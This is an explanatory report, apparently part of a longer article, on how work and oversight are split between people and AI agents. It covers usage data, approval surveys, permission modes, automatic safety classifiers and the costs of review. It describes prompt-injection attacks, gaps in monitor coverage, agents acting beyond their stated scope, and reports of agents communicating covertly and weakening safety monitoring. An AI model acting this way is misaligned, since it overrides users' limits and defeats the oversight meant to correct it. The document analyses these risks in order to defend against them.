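These trends are compatible because approval and interruption are different kinds of oversight. The agent asks for approval before it acts, so the user knows there is a decision to make, even if they make it carelessly. To interrupt, the user has to notice a problem unprompted while the agent is working. Interrupting often only limits damage that withholding approval could have prevented. Limiting the damage may be enough in programming, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but not for a bank transfer.

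Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. To see what the stops were for, the company had Claude group the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
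| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Someone who stops the agent because it is slow may not be checking its work, and even the most common reason includes giving the agent information it lacked. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people missed. It may have risen partly because experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

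As tasks became more complex, Claude Code's own stops increased faster than users' interruptions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice of approaches, which is a planning decision. This may help explain how users can make most planning decisions while giving only a few instructions. It also means users depend on the agent to recognise which choices they would want to make.

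### A score from 1 to 10

The February study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share may be lower on complex tasks because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

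Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is much like the invoice agent writing to suppliers without review.

Claude also scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it is operating independently. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Two groups averaged 8.0 for autonomy but differed widely in risk. Routine checks that computer systems were running properly averaged 1.1 for risk, while adding hidden code that steals access keys averaged 6.0. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, but the two kinds of work would still need very different supervision.

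Anthropic did not define each point on the autonomy scale and treats the scores as comparative. They can help a developer find the kinds of work that agents do with the least direction and see whether agents are moving into riskier work over time. A score doesn't show who checks the work, and neither does a level for a whole agent. But each score applies to a single tool call, so the invoice agent's payments and messages would receive separate scores.

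### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Usage records can show that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about code review and approvals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A profile with one entry for "human review" would therefore overestimate how carefully many developers check what their agents do. Reviewing the code may not reveal the harm from an unchecked action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code.

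Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They point out that quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, but 21% of developers often gave quick approval when agents asked to read passwords and other sensitive files.

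Another result from this survey suggests that many people may already use something close to a single autonomy level, which is a problem for advocates of allocation by function. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The activity still mattered somewhat, as 53% of developers gave high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning.

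The remaining 70.3% of the variation may partly reflect differences in which activities each developer trusts an agent with. If one developer trusts an agent with tests but not documentation, and another does the reverse, the two activities will have the same average even though both developers distinguish between them. Some of the 70.3% is also measurement error, and the survey can't show how much. Wu and colleagues suggest that the design of agents may lead to uniform habits, since many agents set permissions for a whole session instead of for each kind of work.

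Participants in the survey's trial run found it difficult and slow to interpret the five user roles that Feng and colleagues use to define autonomy levels, so the researchers replaced the roles with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

The researchers recruited respondents through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, careless and suspicious ones. The percentages may therefore not apply to developers in general. The comparison between code review and action approval is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

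### What people would like to delegate

There are fewer usage records from outside programming, so researchers have asked people which tasks they would hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, presented 45 hypothetical scenarios to 289 US adults who had used AI before. The scenarios covered nine areas of life, and each person rated one from each area. The researchers distinguish four aspects of delegation:

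| Aspect | What it describes | An example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the task the AI performs | The agent enters all the transfers |
| Collaboration | How far the person stays involved | The clerk answers questions about unusual invoices |
| Leadership | How far the AI directs the work | The agent decides what to work on next |
| Authority | Who approves or overrides important actions | The clerk can refuse any transfer |

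People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the task. But after accounting for other factors, the researchers found no link between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted to automate. Someone can want an agent to do nearly all the work and still want to stay involved, which fits Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are separate dimensions.

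The evidence on authority is weaker because it comes from written answers about how people wanted the AI to do the task, not from ratings. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. The true share could be higher, since the question did not mention approval. The researchers asked it only of people who wanted at least some automation.

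People were most willing to automate travel and communication and least willing to automate mental health and emotional support. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in a quarter of the communication scenarios, the highest share of any area. The experiments with AI agents provide no evidence about how well people oversee communication, so people may be most willing to give up control where researchers know least about what oversight would catch. Answers on personal finance were divided, with 17% favouring delegating everything and 19% favouring delegating nothing, so a company shouldn't assume that the average user wants moderate automation.

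*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compares how much human involvement workers want with how much AI experts think is necessary, across 844 tasks in 104 occupations. It draws on ratings from 1,500 workers, who rated their own tasks, and 52 experts. Both groups used a five-point Human Agency Scale, from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it needs continuous human involvement. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary in 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and in the remaining tasks, about a quarter, the experts saw a greater need for people than the workers did. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then, so experts today would probably think fewer tasks need a person.

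The audit is more detailed than one that rates whole occupations, but it still gives each task a single level. For example, one task for credit analysts is to analyse credit data and financial statements to determine the risk of a loan. An analyst might want to delegate all of the data collection and none of the final judgement. The closest answer on the scale could be H3, an equal partnership, although the analyst doesn't want to share either function equally. H3 was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, but the scale can't distinguish those who want a partner throughout from those who want to divide the task in two.

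The wording of the question also matters. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration they would need to complete the task effectively, then treated the answers as the level of involvement workers wanted. But someone may think a task needs a person and still wish it didn't. When Wheeler and colleagues asked a similar question, the answers were unrelated to how much automation people wanted.

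### Can people do the supervising they want?

A person who wants to keep control of an agent may still be unable to exercise it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, examines supervision in a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test AI agents on routine scientific tasks. Passi and Singh observed the team's work and interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

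They conclude that an overseer needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers concentrated on intervention, and sometimes control, and gave much less attention to knowledge and observation. The fallacy in the title is to assume that anyone with a pause button can supervise the agent, even without knowing when to press it.

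In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's results fell within the permitted range and it passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

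An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by copying last month's payment to the cleaning company instead of reading the new invoice. The amount would be correct until the price changed, and until then a clerk who checked only the amounts would have no reason to suspect a problem.

But reviewing the agent's steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. For another task, classifying when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving, the biologists found a more practical check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one researcher plotted both and looked for the alternating pattern. But this check could miss an error if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, because the plot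 would still look plausible.

The fruit fly case is good evidence that checking results can miss errors in method, but it doesn't show that people can't supervise agents, since the scientists did find the mistake. They were experts, though, and had set aside time to look. The report covers one laboratory in detail and doesn't measure how often overseers fail. The team also examined most work after it was finished, so the fieldwork offers little direct evidence for the report's claim that supervising an agent live is even harder. It does give a reason to doubt that more interruptions mean better oversight, because a user who interrupts in 9% of turns may be stopping the agent for visible problems and missing errors that produce plausible results.

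### Common arrangements and safe ones

None of these studies shows that one split of decisions between people and agents is safer than another, so they give a manager no safety reason to copy the Claude Code users and keep 70% of the planning decisions for people. The surveys record habits and preferences, and the usage records come from one company's products, mainly from programming. Nobody assigned users to different splits at random, so even accurate records of what went wrong could be misleading about which split is safer.

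Suppose a company has records of 2,000 jobs. The agent planned half of them, and people planned the other half. In this invented example, people usually kept the hard jobs for themselves:

| | Agent plans | Person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Easy jobs | 18 errors in 900 jobs (2%) | 1 error in 100 jobs (1%) |
| Hard jobs | 20 errors in 100 jobs (20%) | 90 errors in 900 jobs (10%) |
| All jobs | 38 errors in 1,000 jobs (3.8%) | 91 errors in 1,000 jobs (9.1%) |

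Human planning halves the error rate for both easy and hard jobs. Overall, though, the jobs that people planned went wrong more than twice as often as the jobs the agent planned. A manager who saw only the overall error rates would hand all the planning to the agent.

Researchers can compare jobs of similar difficulty if someone has recorded the difficulty. Anthropic did something like this in its study of expertise, comparing sessions with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value. But it measured whether users achieved their goals, so a session could count as a success even if the agent exposed a customer's password. To find out which split is safer, the company in the example would have to choose at random who plans each job, then count harmful errors as well as completed jobs.

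## How permissions are set function by function, with a worked example

The agent a company buys comes with settings that already divide the work, so the company rarely starts its allocation profile from scratch. Programming agents have the most detailed settings. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both apply different rules to reading, editing, running commands and using the network, and both can have a second AI model approve actions.

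### Modes, rules and sandboxes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, which differ in what the agent may do without asking:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions such as starting a helper agent |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying |
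| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a classifier approves if auto mode is available |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus tools the user approved in advance; the software refuses almost everything else |
| Bypass | Everything, with a few exceptions |

These six modes can't be ranked from least to most autonomous. A user who switches from plan mode to accept-edits gives the agent more freedom to change files but less freedom to run other commands. In "don't ask" mode, the agent never interrupts anyone but is permitted to do very little.

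Users can add rules for particular tools on top of the mode. A rule can allow an action, require the agent to ask first, or forbid the action, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including bypass. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a company can store these rules with the project's code so all its developers share them. It can also require the agent to ask before each use of a particular connector, which is a link to an outside service such as a mail program. Claude Code also keeps some safeguards on messages between sessions in every mode. These controls are the closest it comes to a separate setting for communication.

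A sandbox is a closed-off area of the computer in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can access. Unlike a rule, it limits the damage from a command even when nobody has recognised that command as dangerous.

Many users undo the separation between tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere.

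### A classifier in place of the clerk

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the software handles each action the agent proposes:

1. It lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching, and actions that a narrow user rule allows. It suspends very broad rules, such as the one for Python.
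2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo those changes later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second pass reasons about the action before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the tools' output, because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

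This design limits what the check can catch. If the invoice agent used the same kind of check, the classifier would receive an instruction to pay $840 into a certain account, but not the invoice. It might stop a transfer that nobody had asked for, but it couldn't detect a misread digit.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

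In the March tests, the full check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

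### What people catch when they approve

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, after an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

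| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person reviewing every command alongside auto mode would have stopped only six more, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so human review added even less than its low overall catch rate would suggest.

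The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Together with the experiment, this suggests that an approval is weak evidence that someone reviewed the request, though the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

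People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan needn't contain an error, because the user may prefer another approach. Still, people working on their own projects evidently look at plans more critically than participants in the plan-then-execute experiment did, and a company with little time for review may get more from using it on plans.

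The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone responsible for a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Its field data also favor auto mode: among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

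In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts the argument about fatigue but asks for more independent evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so the classifier had little to stop. As a counterexample, Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" with a second package, which steals data. The command looks routine, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

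### Limits that nobody stated

An independent test gave much worse results, mainly because it tested for a different kind of error. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests deliberately left the limits vague. In one, a user asked the agent to delete stale files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

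During these runs, the automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, once with the original requests and once with a sentence that stated the limits:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
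|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table is more informative about the improvement within each product than about differences between products. It isn't a fair ranking because the samples are small (Claude Code proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions) and each checker judged its own agent's actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A human approver with the same information couldn't have known the limit either, though a careful one might have asked. Stronger models from the same companies did not solve the problem.

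The agents also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions when all three repeated the tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, with none in 384 runs. An allocation profile should therefore name both the tool and what the agent may use it on. For example, "may pay invoices addressed to this branch, from this account" makes clear that the invoice agent may not pay a sister company's bills in the same mailbox, which "may pay invoices" leaves open.

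Stating a limit doesn't enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that people write in Claude Code's instruction files with the controls built into the product. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but that figure is too high, because people agreed with only about a third of the classifier's matches. For example, a permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect file contents.

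Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the harm would be small or reversible. The company would have to decide whether an action can go ahead on those grounds when its clerk has said "no".

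### Codex draws the line around the workspace

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions mainly by type, while Codex sorts them by where they take effect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and usually works in a sandbox limited to the current project. The user separately decides when Codex must ask for permission and whether a person or a reviewer agent answers.

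*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer agent with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions.

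In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deleting and altering data. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test cases, so these percentages can't be used to tell whose checker is better.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it, or hide its intentions behind a harmless-looking request. The sandbox suits programming because much of the work happens in one folder. It would help the invoice agent little, because the bank and suppliers are outside the sandbox and nearly every important action would go to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a more useful model for payments. The company lets its own agents reach expected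 internet destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The invoice agent could have a similar list of known supplier accounts.

### What the settings leave open

These settings mostly control tool use. If the company tried to turn its invoice agent's profile into product settings of the same kind, several entries would be only partly covered:

| Function | What the settings can do | What they leave open |
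|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Limit which files and sites the agent may read | Whether it read them correctly, and what it dropped |
| Planning | Make the agent present a plan before it acts | Later changes of plan that use only permitted actions |
| Tool use | Allow, ask about, check or forbid each kind of action | Harmful uses of a permitted action |
| Verification | Run a check if someone sets one up | Who decides that the result is correct |
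| Communication | Require approval for a mail tool, or block it | Promises and mistakes in permitted messages, and errors in the agent's reports to its user |

The permission settings leave the largest gap in verification. An automatic approver checks whether an action is safe and authorised, but an authorised payment can still be for the wrong amount. Claude Code skips the classifier for edits in the project folder because someone can review them later, but the permission mode doesn't require that review. The settings also don't record who is responsible for an error, so the company has to write that down elsewhere.

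### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include some that select job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not an agent that only pays suppliers.

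The article requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context, but it doesn't define levels of autonomy or divide a system's work into functions such as planning and verification. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, including understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. The overseer must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much, so a company whose staff approve everything by reflex could hardly claim effective oversight. The article does set a rule for one particular step, requiring at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions.

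These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

### From task features back to tiers

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams of people and AI, offers a procedure for choosing how much to delegate. The team rates each task on four features: how well defined it is, how easily someone can check it, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done this kind of task before. A matrix then turns the ratings into a tier:

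| Task | Minor consequences | Medium consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to check, mature record | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Well defined, easy to check, established record | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Well defined, fairly easy to check, established record | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium definition and checking, established record | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium definition and checking, emerging record | 2 | 1 | No AI |
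| Poorly defined or hard to check | 1 | 1 | No AI |
| Unproven record | 1, as a pilot | 1, as a pilot | No AI |

At tier 1 the AI assists a person. At tier 2 it produces the work and a person reviews all of it. At tier 3 people check a sample, starting at 20%, and at tier 4 they mainly watch for exceptions. A task moves up only after several cycles with few errors, but any team member can move it down immediately. Every output has a named human owner.

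The matrix has no row for seven of the 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 4) of the first, second and fourth features, including a well-defined, easily checked task with an emerging record. Bara's example also assigns tier 2 to a documentation task with an emerging record and medium consequences, but the matrix never assigns that tier to such a task. Bara hasn't tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates that need calibration.

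A team could rate each of the invoice agent's functions as a separate task. Suppose planning and messages have medium ratings and an established record, while payment is well defined and easy to check, with a mature record but serious consequences if it goes wrong. All three would fall in tier 2, and the clerk would review everything. The tier does not show that payment is there only because of those consequences, and the matrix does not account for the burden of the review itself.

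### Pricing each review

A company can estimate whether a review is worth its cost. It pays when:

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. All the numbers in this example are invented, and each is per invoice:

| Function | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss | Catch rate | Loss avoided | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
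| Planning | 1% | $500 | $5.00 | 80% | $4.00 | $2 |
| Payment | 0.2% | $500 | $1.00 | 80% | $0.80 | $2 |
| Messages | 0.5% | $100 | $0.50 | 90% | $0.45 | $1 |

Only the planning review avoids more than it costs. The total for each arrangement is the cost of reviewing plus the expected loss from errors that get through:

| Arrangement | Reviewing | Remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $5.00 | $1.25 | $6.25 |
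| Review nothing | $0.00 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Review planning only | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |

If the company had one setting for the whole agent, it would choose between the first two rows and save 25 cents per invoice by reviewing everything. Setting each function separately saves another $1.75 per invoice, or $875 a month for 500 invoices.

With these numbers, reviewing every payment would cost $2 per payment to prevent an average loss of $1, even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Many managers would still have chosen to review payments, because that is where money leaves the company. But the company could review only the payments where a mistake would be expensive. At the same error rate (0.2%) and catch rate (80%), review saves more than it costs on any transfer where a mistake would cost more than $1,250, since 0.2% × 80% × $1,250 = $2.

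### When reviewers miss more

The result depends on the catch rate. Planning review costs $2 per invoice, so it breaks even when the reviewer catches 40% of the $5 expected loss. In the code review experiment, people fixed 39% of silent defects. At that rate, planning review would avoid $1.95 in losses per invoice, five cents less than it costs. At the 13.6% rate from the approval experiment, it would avoid only 68 cents. Neither task closely resembles checking a payment schedule, but both results suggest that 80% is optimistic.

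A company should therefore measure its clerk's catch rate by planting errors, and estimate the agent's error rate by checking a random sample. Sampling is never the cheapest option in this calculation. Reviewing a fifth of payments would cost 40 cents per invoice and avoid 16 cents of losses. The company would spend the other 24 cents to estimate the error rate, which it needs for the calculation.

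### A check that shares the agent's blind spots

Suppose the company adds an automatic check on payments, and a test shows that it catches 90% of errors. But the checker uses the same model as the agent and can't detect half of the agent's errors. Of 1,000 payment errors, it would miss those 500 and catch 450 of the rest, so its real catch rate is 45%. The check would prevent 45 cents of losses per invoice instead of 90, which could still make it worth adding if it costs a few cents.

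The company might add a clerk who catches 80% of the errors that the automatic check lets through. If the check misses 10% of errors, 2% remain after the clerk's review (10% × 20%). If shared blind spots cause the check to miss 55%, 11% remain. This assumes that the clerk doesn't share those blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, people did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, so the real figure could be higher.

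Testing the checker only on random typing errors planted by the company would hide the problem. The checker may catch 90% of them, because they aren't the mistakes its own model tends to make. The company should also test it on errors the agent actually made, such as those that suppliers reported.

### What the calculation leaves out

An average loss can hide a rare but very large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one invoice in 100,000 leads the agent to send away $400,000. This adds $4 to the expected loss per payment, so review with an 80% catch rate now avoids $4.00 instead of 80 cents, which easily justifies the $2 it costs. But at 500 invoices a month, 100,000 invoices would take the company almost 17 years, so it can't estimate this risk from its own records. It might also go bankrupt before its losses average out. A daily limit at the bank would be cheaper than reviewing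 every payment. HAIF's rule that serious consequences always require full review is a cruder protection against the same risk.

The calculation also treats the functions as separate. A clerk who reviews the payment schedule may spot a wrong account there, which makes reviewing payments less useful. But a clerk who stops looking at payments may lose the knowledge needed to judge the schedule. Adding a review can also make existing reviews worse if people refuse fewer bad requests as the number of requests grows.

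Finally, the error rates are valid only if mistakes don't depend on which functions people review. A fraudster who learns that the clerk reads only the schedule will attack the payments instead. An agent pursuing a goal its owner didn't intend could likewise act through a function that nobody reviews, or interfere with the review. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July. In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

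Assigning monitoring to people in a profile doesn't stop an agent from switching the monitoring off, so the company has to enforce the important entries with controls the agent can't change. The bank can refuse transfers above the daily limit, the agent's login can lack permission to add payees, and a separate system can keep the logs. Willison draws a similar conclusion about programming agents and now wants to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agents.
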